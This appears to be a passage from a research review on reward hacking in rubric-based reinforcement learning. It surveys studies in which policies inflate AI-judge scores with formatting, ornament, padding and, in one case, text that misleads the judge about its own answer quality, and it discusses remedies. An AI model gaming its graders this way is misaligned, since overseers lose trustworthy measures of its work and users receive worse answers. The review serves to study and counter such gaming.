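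The evidence that judges misapply clear criteria is stronger. Reversing the rubric's numbers affects their scores, even though the rubric defines each one, and they overlook missing hedges that human readers notice. Better wording alone won't fix either fault. A developer whose policy earns reward for ornament should therefore test the judge on a few clear criteria with known answers before rewriting the vague one. If the judge fails those, it may keep rewarding ornament under the new wording.

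## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric?

A model's reward can rise during training because its answers improve or because the judge overrates them. To tell the two apart, researchers save the model at intervals and have better judges rescore its answers. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with small open models and medical questions, and found that the reward kept rising after the quality of the answers had stalled or begun to fall. Few of these experiments varied the wording of the criteria, so readers have to work out whether each result came from vague wording, missing criteria, wrong weights or a judge that misapplied a clear criterion.

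### Judges that accept too much

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both subjects.

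Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
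| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's new credit was for criteria that no panel judge thought it had met. The reward calculated from the panel's marks rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. Exploitation rates also climbed by about 25 points in models two and four times the size.

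Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 34.6%, the judge treated something the answer only implied or left out as stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were similar. Accepting part of a requirement clearly misapplies the criterion, because judges had instructions to pass a criterion only if the answer met all of it.

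The other mistakes also look like misapplication, but the method is biased toward that diagnosis. A language model explained each case in a sentence that had to begin "The verifier failed because it", so it could not attribute the failure to an unclear criterion. The exploitation rate also tends to miss vagueness. If a criterion is vague, the three panel judges may disagree about it or may all share the training judge's bias toward bullet points, and the rate counts neither case as an error.

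The researchers also propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure the probability the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. That probability should rise as long as training is teaching the policy to do what the rubric requires without being shown it. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model could already earn 0.75 from the panel in medicine, about twice the best score achieved by training with the weak judge. So the model could already meet most of the criteria and mainly lacked information about what they were.

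A judge can fail even when it has the correct answer to compare with. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an unintended case in one of 16 training runs, where Qwen3-4B learned only from GPT-4o's verdict on whether its answers to factual questions matched the correct ones. After about 400 steps, its scores rose sharply, even on questions it had never trained on. In a final check on 150 of those questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. The model had learned to write headers, bold text, bullets and sections titled "Key context". GPT-4o graded the same answers five times and passed between 32% and 34% each time, so it consistently overscored them.

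Su then asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers without changing their content, and the same judge's scores rose by 7 to 13 points. Some of that rise may have come from GPT-4o correcting wrong answers while reformatting them, and Su doesn't report checking for this. When a stronger model did the reformatting, scores rose by 12 to 17 points, which either the formatting or corrected answers could explain.

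The fault lay with the judge, because "Matches the correct answer" is not a vague criterion. The grading instructions were also long, with worked examples and rules for borderline cases. Su replaced them with a five-line prompt and hasn't seen the problem since. That is weak evidence for short prompts, because the problem had appeared in only one run of 16. At that rate, 20 further runs would have a 27% chance of all looking normal even if the new prompt made no difference.

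### Which biases a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's habits to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to the reward. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score if the answer has a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions to follow) and HealthBench (medical conversations). In six of the eight runs, the policy adopted the rewarded feature while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell.

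The table shows when this began. The odds ratio, taken from the first 60 steps, is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer had it. A ratio of 1 means the feature was unrelated to quality.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
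| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both datasets, the policy adopted features sooner if they already tended to accompany good answers, as the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues predicts. Six runs of one small model can't establish a general law, but the pattern suggests a problem for criteria like "well organised". Bullets often accompany organised answers, so if a judge favours them, a policy would learn to use them early.

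The self-praising policy trained on HealthBench scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues planted the bias in the judge and did not change the criteria, but the policy would receive the same rewards if a judge added the bonus because a loose criterion allowed it.

### What the rubric leaves out

Replacing a weak judge with a strong one doesn't solve every problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it could see each prompt's rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it couldn't.

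| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more false claims. The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which gave 90.2% of their weight to the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to criteria that an answer could fail by saying something false or unwanted. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding material, and it loses little if some of that material is wrong or irrelevant. In terms of the four faults, criteria are missing, and the few that would restrain the policy have too little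 weight. Both faults can occur even when the criteria are clearly worded, as in "Lists at least three symptoms."

The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because judges without the prompt's rubric still used another one. They were given written definitions of the five qualities and an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the training rubric encouraged. No human readers compared the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't retrain the policy with more criteria against errors and padding, which would have tested their explanation directly.

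### When easy criteria make up for a hard one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the same reversal to a different cause. A rubric reward adds up points across criteria, so a medical answer that omits the instruction to call an ambulance can make up the lost points by mentioning hydration, rest and a follow-up appointment.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the score on HealthBench under the criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

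Before training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases to see how the edits changed the reward. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing alone.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

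R = Σ(W_g · s_g) / Σ(W_g)

Here W_g is the total weight of the criteria in group g, and s_g is 1 if the answer meets them all and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria in two groups of five, and an answer meets all of them except the instruction to call an ambulance. A plain sum gives it 0.9, but ProRubric gives it 0.5. Each group also has a failure clause, for example that the advice would delay urgent care. If the clause applies, the answer gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains.

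The table compares versions of the reward, with results averaged over three training runs each.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
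| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, same criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost in training, so vague wording can't explain the whole loss. Wrong weights are the closest match among the four faults, although tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help. The broader problem is that the score combines its parts in the wrong way, which Messick also counted as a flaw. A single overall score did about as well as ProRubric, which fits the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that an overall rating beat a fixed sum.

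*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, but its results support both. The added criterion in the last two rows requires an answer to address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the plain sum recovered 8.2 points, ProRubric alone recovered 10.8, and the two together recovered 17.1, or 61% of the loss. Missing criteria and a bad way of adding up the scores therefore seem to have done separate damage.

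The added criterion is vague, since "suit the person asking" has no clear boundary. The training judge also applied it poorly. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of original answers that had failed the criterion and found 52% of the failures unwarranted. Adding the criterion still helped, so a vague criterion for something important can be much better than none. Part of the gain may come from training on nearly the same thing that the physicians' criteria check in the test.

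None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its original level, though the measured loss depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a drop of only 8.2 points.

### Do generic criteria cause the decline?

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives loose wording a larger role. Writing specific criteria for tens of thousands of prompts is hard, so generic ones such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized" recur across the dataset. A habit that satisfies one of these, such as opening with a bulleted summary, earns reward on every prompt with that criterion throughout training.

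GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of Qwen3 models of three sizes during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models on questions from outside the training set. On difficult medical questions, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

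Their remedy is to drop a new random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, from the reward at each step. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is dropped.

A little algebra shows what this does. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, w_k the weight of criterion k, and d_k the amount by which a response's mark on that criterion exceeds the group's average. With every criterion in place, the response leads the group by Σ(w_k · d_k). With random dropping, its lead has

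mean (1 − f) · Σ(w_k · d_k) and variance f(1 − f) · Σ(w_k² · d_k²)

Dropping criteria shrinks the mean by the same factor for every response, which makes no difference once GRPO has divided by the spread of the rewards. The variance, however, differs between responses. If f is 0.5 and all weights are 1, a response that leads by 0.5 on one criterion and a response that leads by 0.1 on each of five both have a mean lead of 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.25 for the first and 0.11 for the second. The reward is therefore noisier for a trick that raises the score on one criterion than for improvement across several, and the policy should learn the trick more slowly.

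Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. It also has a drawback: a response that scores ahead of others only because it finds the right diagnosis gets the same noisy reward as one that scores ahead only because it adds a summary.

Dropping half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave the largest model late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The best scores reached during training hardly changed, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Dropping similarly worded criteria together usually helped a little more, because otherwise a near-copy of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same trick.

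Most of these figures come from single runs. The researchers repeated one dropout setting, the medium-sized model in medicine with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2%, three points above training without dropout, but the second scored 23.1%, which is no improvement. The seven-point gain in science is larger than the difference between these two runs, but the medical gains may be partly luck.

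The study doesn't isolate wording, because no run changed the text of a criterion. Random dropping removes precise and vague criteria at the same rate. It should also make a judge's mistakes harder to exploit, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly credited many clear criteria in work by Mahmoud and colleagues. A more direct test would drop only the generic criteria in one run and only the prompt-specific ones in another.

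Some of the headers may have come from precise criteria. Yang and colleagues print a rubric for a question about rolling a die, and one of its criteria requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. A medical rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy that meets these criteria has done what the rubric required, so the fault lies in the rubric for giving them any weight.

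### How much can vague wording explain?

For the medical policy they trained with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues report the weight of each kind of criterion and how often answers met it before and after training. Multiplying the weight by the improvement gives a rough estimate of each kind's share of the total gain.

| What the criterion rewards | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Share of gain |
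|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 45% |
| Listing items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 24% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 22% |
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 6% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 5% |
| Being correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 1% |
| Avoiding something | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −2% |

(A few unclassified criteria make up the rest.)

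Style criteria, such as "clear, jargon-free language", accounted for only about 5% of the gain. Safety disclaimers accounted for more than four times as much, and whether an answer advises seeing a doctor is hardly vague. The estimate is crude because some style criteria are precise and some other criteria are vague. For example, an answer can "discuss treatment options" in one sentence or in ten. But even if every criterion about style or about mentioning a topic were vague, together they would account for about a tenth of the gain.

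Results from these rubrics may understate the problem elsewhere, because most of the rubrics' weight is on facts, whereas a rubric for ordinary conversation might consist mainly of words like "helpful" and "engaging". The studies also overlap, since Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all took their medical rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. The first two studies come largely from Scale AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in what counts as a good rubric.

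Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, saw a similar decline with rubrics that physicians had written, so automatic generation isn't the only cause. They also come closest to testing wording during training. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the model should ask where the patient lives. It only says that guidelines differ by region, but the judge gives it credit. That decision is defensible if the criterion reads "considers the patient's location" but wrong if it reads "asks for the patient's location".

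Judges often make the second kind of error. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleted everything that a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Another language model decided what each criterion required, so in some of these cases the judge may have read a loose criterion more generously than that model did.

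In Fan and Yoon's method, a language model rewrites unclear criteria during training, the rubric's weights shift towards criteria the policy keeps failing, and an answer earns credit only for content that the judge can find in it. Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 on difficult medical questions before training and 13.0 after training with the full method. Ordinary training on the original wording reached 10.6, while a new run trained on the final, reworded rubric alone reached only 9.0. This suggests that wording contributed little to the improvement by itself. It doesn't show that clearer wording is useless, because each figure comes from one run and the final rubric had adapted to mistakes that a policy makes late in training.

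Loose criteria don't always lead to worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, then scored their appropriateness on four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first. Training with a plain weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, where the rubric criteria are presumably loosest. The paper doesn't settle why. Because an AI judge also scored appropriateness, the writing may really have improved, or the policy may have learned a preference shared by the training and evaluation judges.

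## What happens when the criterion is a matter of taste?

Two readers can agree on what "vivid" means and still disagree about whether a story is vivid. A criterion of taste is therefore harder to fix than one that is only vague, because defining the word may not end the disagreement. The scores are also harder to check. A researcher can compare a medical answer with the correct diagnosis, but for "vivid", "original" or "engaging" the closest thing to a correct answer is what readers prefer, which varies from reader to reader.

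### Predicting readers' choices

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) has a test set of 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories to a shared prompt and other users vote on them. The two stories in a pair differ by at least 25% in votes. The story with more votes is always the later one, so it didn't win by having more time to collect them. It was also the longer story in 65% of the pairs at first, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story won.

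Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, picked the readers' favourite 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. Making such a model write out its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. When Fein and colleagues skipped the step that balanced length, their reward model strongly preferred the longer story.

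The best reward model did much worse on stories written by AI. It ranked new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and 46 people compared its top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories for each prompt. They chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, although these should have been the easiest pairs to tell apart. The stories may have been too alike for anyone to choose consistently, or the model may have learned what separates one Reddit story from another, which is little help with two stories from the same language model. A policy in training produces only AI stories, so a developer should give more weight to the 56.4% than to the 78%.

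*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, in which a judge has to pick the best of four stories and guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%, while the best conventional reward model scored 49.7%. The researchers' own reward model, StoryReward, scored 75.0%. Existing models were generally better at picking the best story when it stood out for its fluency than when it stood out for its creativity or characterisation. They did much worse when a person had written the best story and language models had written the others, which Xia and colleagues interpret as a preference for machine-written stories. In this part of the test the human story is always the right answer, so that interpretation depends on the human stories really being better. Elsewhere in the test, four language models voted on most of the rankings before people checked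 them, which may have favoured AI judges.

A second experiment avoids both problems. One language model generated 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, people ranked them, and several reward models then each selected one story per premise. People had ranked StoryReward's selection above the other model's in 68% to 75% of cases and below it in 14% to 26%, depending on which of five other reward models it was compared with.

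### What professional writers change

Votes show which story won but not what was wrong with the loser. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used corrections instead. Professional writers edited 1,282 paragraphs drafted by language models to remove faults such as clichés and redundancy. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They trained a small reward model to prefer the edited version and to predict the scores.

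The reward model averaged 74.3% accuracy on 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. A program that only detects AI-written text scored 65.0%, higher than any of the general-purpose models. One of the five collections pairs human writing with AI writing, and the reward model got 99.8% of those pairs right. Without that collection, the averages are 67.9% for the reward model, 63.5% for o3 and 56.2% for the detector. More than half of the reward model's lead over o3 therefore came from distinguishing human writing from AI writing. Human authorship is a fair cue to quality as long as people write better than models, but a policy could learn to sound human without writing any better.

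Nine professional writers then judged the reward model's choices. Language models edited each of 100 AI drafts in 20 ways, and the reward model chose the version it scored highest. The writers ranked that version against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point.

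Chakrabarty and colleagues still consider the edited text far below expert quality. Their main evidence is that a retrained version of the reward model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompts contained little detail. Those scores may exaggerate the gap, since the original version could tell human from AI writing almost perfectly. The researchers also used the reward model only to choose among finished edits, not to train a policy, which would have been a tougher test.

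These reward models do poorly on one another's tests. The one trained on professional edits picked the best of four stories in Xia and colleagues' test 24.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. The LitBench model averaged 53% on the five collections that Chakrabarty and colleagues used, where guessing gives 50%. This may be partly because the edited texts are single paragraphs and the others are whole stories, but the readers also differ. A developer who uses one of these models to reward "good writing" is choosing between the taste of Reddit voters and that of professional writers, perhaps without meaning to.

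### A high score for creative writing

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against. They treated one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' outputs.

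Every policy trained with a judge that gave a score immediately ended up with high rewards from that judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving one of these judges a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b, raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its policies deteriorated in the same way. A reasoning judge had nearly the same agreement, 0.89, but its policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. Agreement measured before training therefore didn't predict whether gpt-oss-120b's scores would rise or fall.

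The rising scores also failed to reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues read the output of one of these policies, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it no longer did what users asked. The policy had learned to write text that misled the judge about the task and about the quality of its own answer. This also worked on a judge that was not used in its training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to the baseline model's 89.6% of the time. The policy was built on a small, old model, but it scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%).

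The judges misapplied their instructions, and the wording was not to blame, because no reading of "creative" covers what this policy wrote. The evidence is mixed on whether judges are easier to mislead when there is no right answer to check. The same policy won only 39.1% of the time on the benchmark's hard technical prompts, but a second policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Reading a few of either policy's outputs would have exposed the problem immediately.

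### How "vivid" becomes purple

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The rubric adds points for six qualities, including a distinctive voice, well-realised scenes and emotional richness, and subtracts points for ten kinds of fault. The researchers added one of these faults, "overwrought language", after models trained towards the good qualities produced "systematically purple prose". A model can easily add metaphors to a bad story, just as it can add bulleted summaries to a disorganised answer.

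The penalty didn't fully fix this. In a blind test, two raters preferred the trained model to the original 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half, but they repeatedly found its language heavy, full of jargon or forced. Rajendhran and colleagues didn't train a model without the penalty, so nobody knows how much worse the prose would have been.

They also added a human-written story to the group of responses for each prompt. The policy writes five stories, and a published story from an anthology joins them as the sixth. Its influence on training is

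A* = α · (r* − μ) / σ

where r* is the reward the judge gives the published story, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's own five rewards, and α rises to 0.4 early in training. Suppose the policy's stories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the published story earns 0.70. It is then three standard deviations above the mean, and A* is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Training makes the policy more likely to write that text, including merits that no criterion mentions. The judge still decides how strongly, however. If it undervalues a fine, restrained story, A* will be small or even negative.

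Training with the published stories helped only slightly more than ordinary training. With GPT-5.4 applying the training rubric, the original model scored 18.5, ordinary training raised this to 49.7, and training with the published stories raised it to 52.1. The difference was larger for requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words, where ordinary training scored 37.7 and training with the published stories scored 44.1, but each figure comes from a single training run. GPT-5.4 also gave its own stories 72.4 and the published ones 68.7, which may mean that its stories are better or that it is biased toward its own style.

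Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, claims that automatic graders reward overwritten prose. In one of its examples, expert writers rejected a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, while a Claude-based grader preferred it to a plainer story on seven of nine criteria, including coherence. The grader favoured the plainer story on the other two, verbosity and "poetic overload". In this case, it detected the ornament when a criterion covered it and seems to have rewarded it on other criteria. Surge AI picked the example and benefits from the conclusion, so the example can't show how common the problem is.

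### Comparing stories instead of scoring them

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) changed how the judge uses the rubric. Their 13 criteria for stories are mostly matters of taste, such as "Does the story evoke a genuine emotional response?" When they trained Qwen3-4B in the usual way, with an absolute score on a fixed rubric, the reward climbed steadily, but the win rate of its stories against those of the original model stalled.

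In a separate test, several policies each trained on one criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Each policy kept improving on its own criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Vague wording may not be the cause, because a single criterion leaves out nearly everything else that matters in a story.

Their method therefore starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, also now compares the policy's stories for a prompt two at a time on each criterion instead of giving absolute scores. A story's reward is the fraction of comparisons it wins. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately. The researchers ran the same experiment with health questions, where the criteria are easier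 to check.

| Training method | Stories: win rate against original model | Health: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Criteria added in turn, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added in turn, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Nearly all the benefit came from comparing for stories, and from adding the criteria in turn for health questions. Motwani and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can give a meaningful absolute score for "lists all side effects", but for "has a clear plot structure" it can only tell which of two stories does better. The pattern is striking, but it comes from two subjects and one small model. Each story figure is also based on only 40 pairs, so the difference between 69.6% and 73.9% could easily be due to chance.

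Three professional annotators confirmed the improvement. They compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, with moderate agreement (kappa = 0.548). They were no more likely to prefer it when it was longer.

Comparing stories within a group doesn't protect against a judge that can be fooled, as Liu and colleagues' second policy shows. But it does prevent a policy from raising its average reward by making every story more ornate, because the average within a group is always one half. If the judge likes ornament, the policy can still gain by making one story more ornate than the others.

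### Can taste be taken apart?

These methods reflect two views of what a judgement of taste is. On one view, it consists of smaller judgements that a judge can make separately. Editors work partly this way, since they can strike out a cliché without a theory of good prose. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the professionals' edits to a paragraph one at a time, each edit raised the reward model's median score by about 0.2, although the model had not been trained on half-edited paragraphs.

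Motwani and colleagues add a mathematical argument for separate judgements. Suppose a judge compares two stories as wholes, and criterion m has a share α of the total weight. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers the first story is

p = σ(β(αΔ + Z))

where Δ is the first story's lead on criterion m, Z is its weighted lead on everything else, β is the judge's sensitivity to differences, and σ is the curve that reward models use to turn a difference in reward into a probability. If the judge compares the stories on criterion m alone, the probability is σ(βΔ). The lead on m therefore moves the overall verdict only α times as much. Statistical information depends on the square of that effect, so for a close comparison the overall verdict carries α² times as much information about m. With 13 equally weighted criteria, one overall verdict reveals about 1/169 as much about originality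 as a verdict on originality alone.

This is a good reason to judge originality separately if the aim is to teach it. But the model assumes that a story's quality is a weighted sum of its parts. A developer who cares only about overall quality loses nothing by using an overall verdict, because it measures that quality directly.

In a 2009 article, the education researcher Royce Sadler objected to university teachers grading against criteria fixed in advance. A teacher may find a piece of work brilliant even though it is unremarkable on each listed criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. The criteria overlap, so one merit can earn credit twice. Any list is also a selection from an open-ended set, and a work may succeed or fail because of something that isn't on the list. Sadler concluded that teachers should judge the work as a whole first and then explain their judgement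 with whatever criteria are relevant to that work. None of his objections depends on a criterion being vague, so clearer wording wouldn't answer them.

Two results are relevant to the disagreement, but neither settles it. Motwani and colleagues' annotators preferred the trained model's story overall in 70.5% of pairs, but on no single criterion in more than 66.5%. This could mean, as Sadler might argue, that the whole is more than its parts, or only that several small advantages add up to a larger one. Fein and colleagues also predicted Reddit votes with 61.2% accuracy from just 32 automatically extracted features, many of which they could put into words, such as a narrator's inner thoughts or witty dialogue. That is 40% of the way from guessing to the full reward model's 78%. A longer list of features might close the gap, or some of what the full model captures might be impossible to list.

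If Sadler is right, having experts compare whole works is the better measure, but it requires experts who agree. Fein and colleagues cite 1982 research by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert readers agreed closely when they ranked creative prose and poetry. Diederich's readers agreed far less about student essays, but many of them didn't teach writing. Surface features can also sway readers who judge whole works, as happened when people judging without guidance preferred lists.

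A bigger obstacle is the cost of having experts compare the tens of thousands of stories that a training run produces. A reward model has to stand in for them, and the LitBench result suggests how badly it can judge a policy's own stories. Experts can, however, read a sample during training and report what put them off. The penalty for overwrought language began in much this way. Nobody had thought to list the fault before reading the stories, as Sadler would expect, but once it had a name, an AI judge could at least look for it.

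## Does more precise wording solve the problem?

Rewriting a vague criterion more precisely can stop a particular surface feature from earning reward. But the new wording usually lets a different one earn reward and omits part of what the old wording meant, so a developer has to decide whether the change is worth making.

### One criterion rewritten as five

Suppose a judge uses the criterion "the answer is well organised and engaging" to grade an answer to a teenager who asks why the sea is salty. A good answer covers three stages: rain dissolves minerals in rock, rivers carry them to the sea, and water evaporates while the salt stays behind. Under this criterion, the judge could give credit for headings, a bulleted summary or a few exclamation marks. The table replaces it with four criteria worth one point each and a one-point penalty.

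| New criterion | What it shuts out | What it lets in | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two sentences say where the salt comes from | A bulleted preview or a warm-up paragraph | A clear opening followed by a muddle | Openings that make the reader curious first |
| Each stage comes after the stage it depends on | Headings and numbers on badly ordered text | Long-winded stages joined by "first" and "next" | Other good orders, such as starting at the sea and working back |
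| Every paragraph adds a relevant fact or reason | Repetition and closing summaries | Extra length, as long as each paragraph adds some detail | Recaps that help a reader keep track |
| A comparison with something familiar explains one of the stages | Metaphors that explain nothing | Stock comparisons | Humour, surprise and a distinctive voice |
| Penalty: the answer praises the question or calls the subject fascinating | Enthusiasm in place of content | Other ornament, such as exclamation marks | Warmth that some readers would welcome |

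Suppose one answer takes the three stages in order and compares evaporation to a pan of salty water boiling dry. It earns all four points but may still be dull. Another answer begins with a shipwrecked sailor dying of thirst at sea before explaining the salt. It may be more engaging, but it loses a point for its opening.

"Engaging" describes an effect on the reader, while the new criteria describe features of the text that often produce it. A judge given the word "engaging" has to choose some visible sign of it. With the new criteria, the rubric writer chooses the signs in advance and can pick ones that are hard to fake, such as a comparison that works only if the answer gets evaporation right.

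The more precise wording also ties the rubric to one prompt. The criterion "Each stage comes after the stage it depends on" can't be used to grade a reply that names the capital of Peru. Precise criteria therefore usually have to be written new for each prompt, and at the scale of model training, another language model normally writes them.

### Specific criteria as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of four criteria (whether a response was correct, complete, concise and genuinely helpful) did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. But the two differed in coverage and weights as well as wording. Another of their experiments is a closer test of whether spelling out criteria helps. They trained policies on 3,500 medical prompts and tested them on 1,000 others from HealthBench. In one run, the judge compared each response with a reference answer and gave a single rating,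 and the policy scored 31.7%. In another, a language model first turned the reference answer into criteria, the judge rated responses against those, and the policy scored 35.9%.

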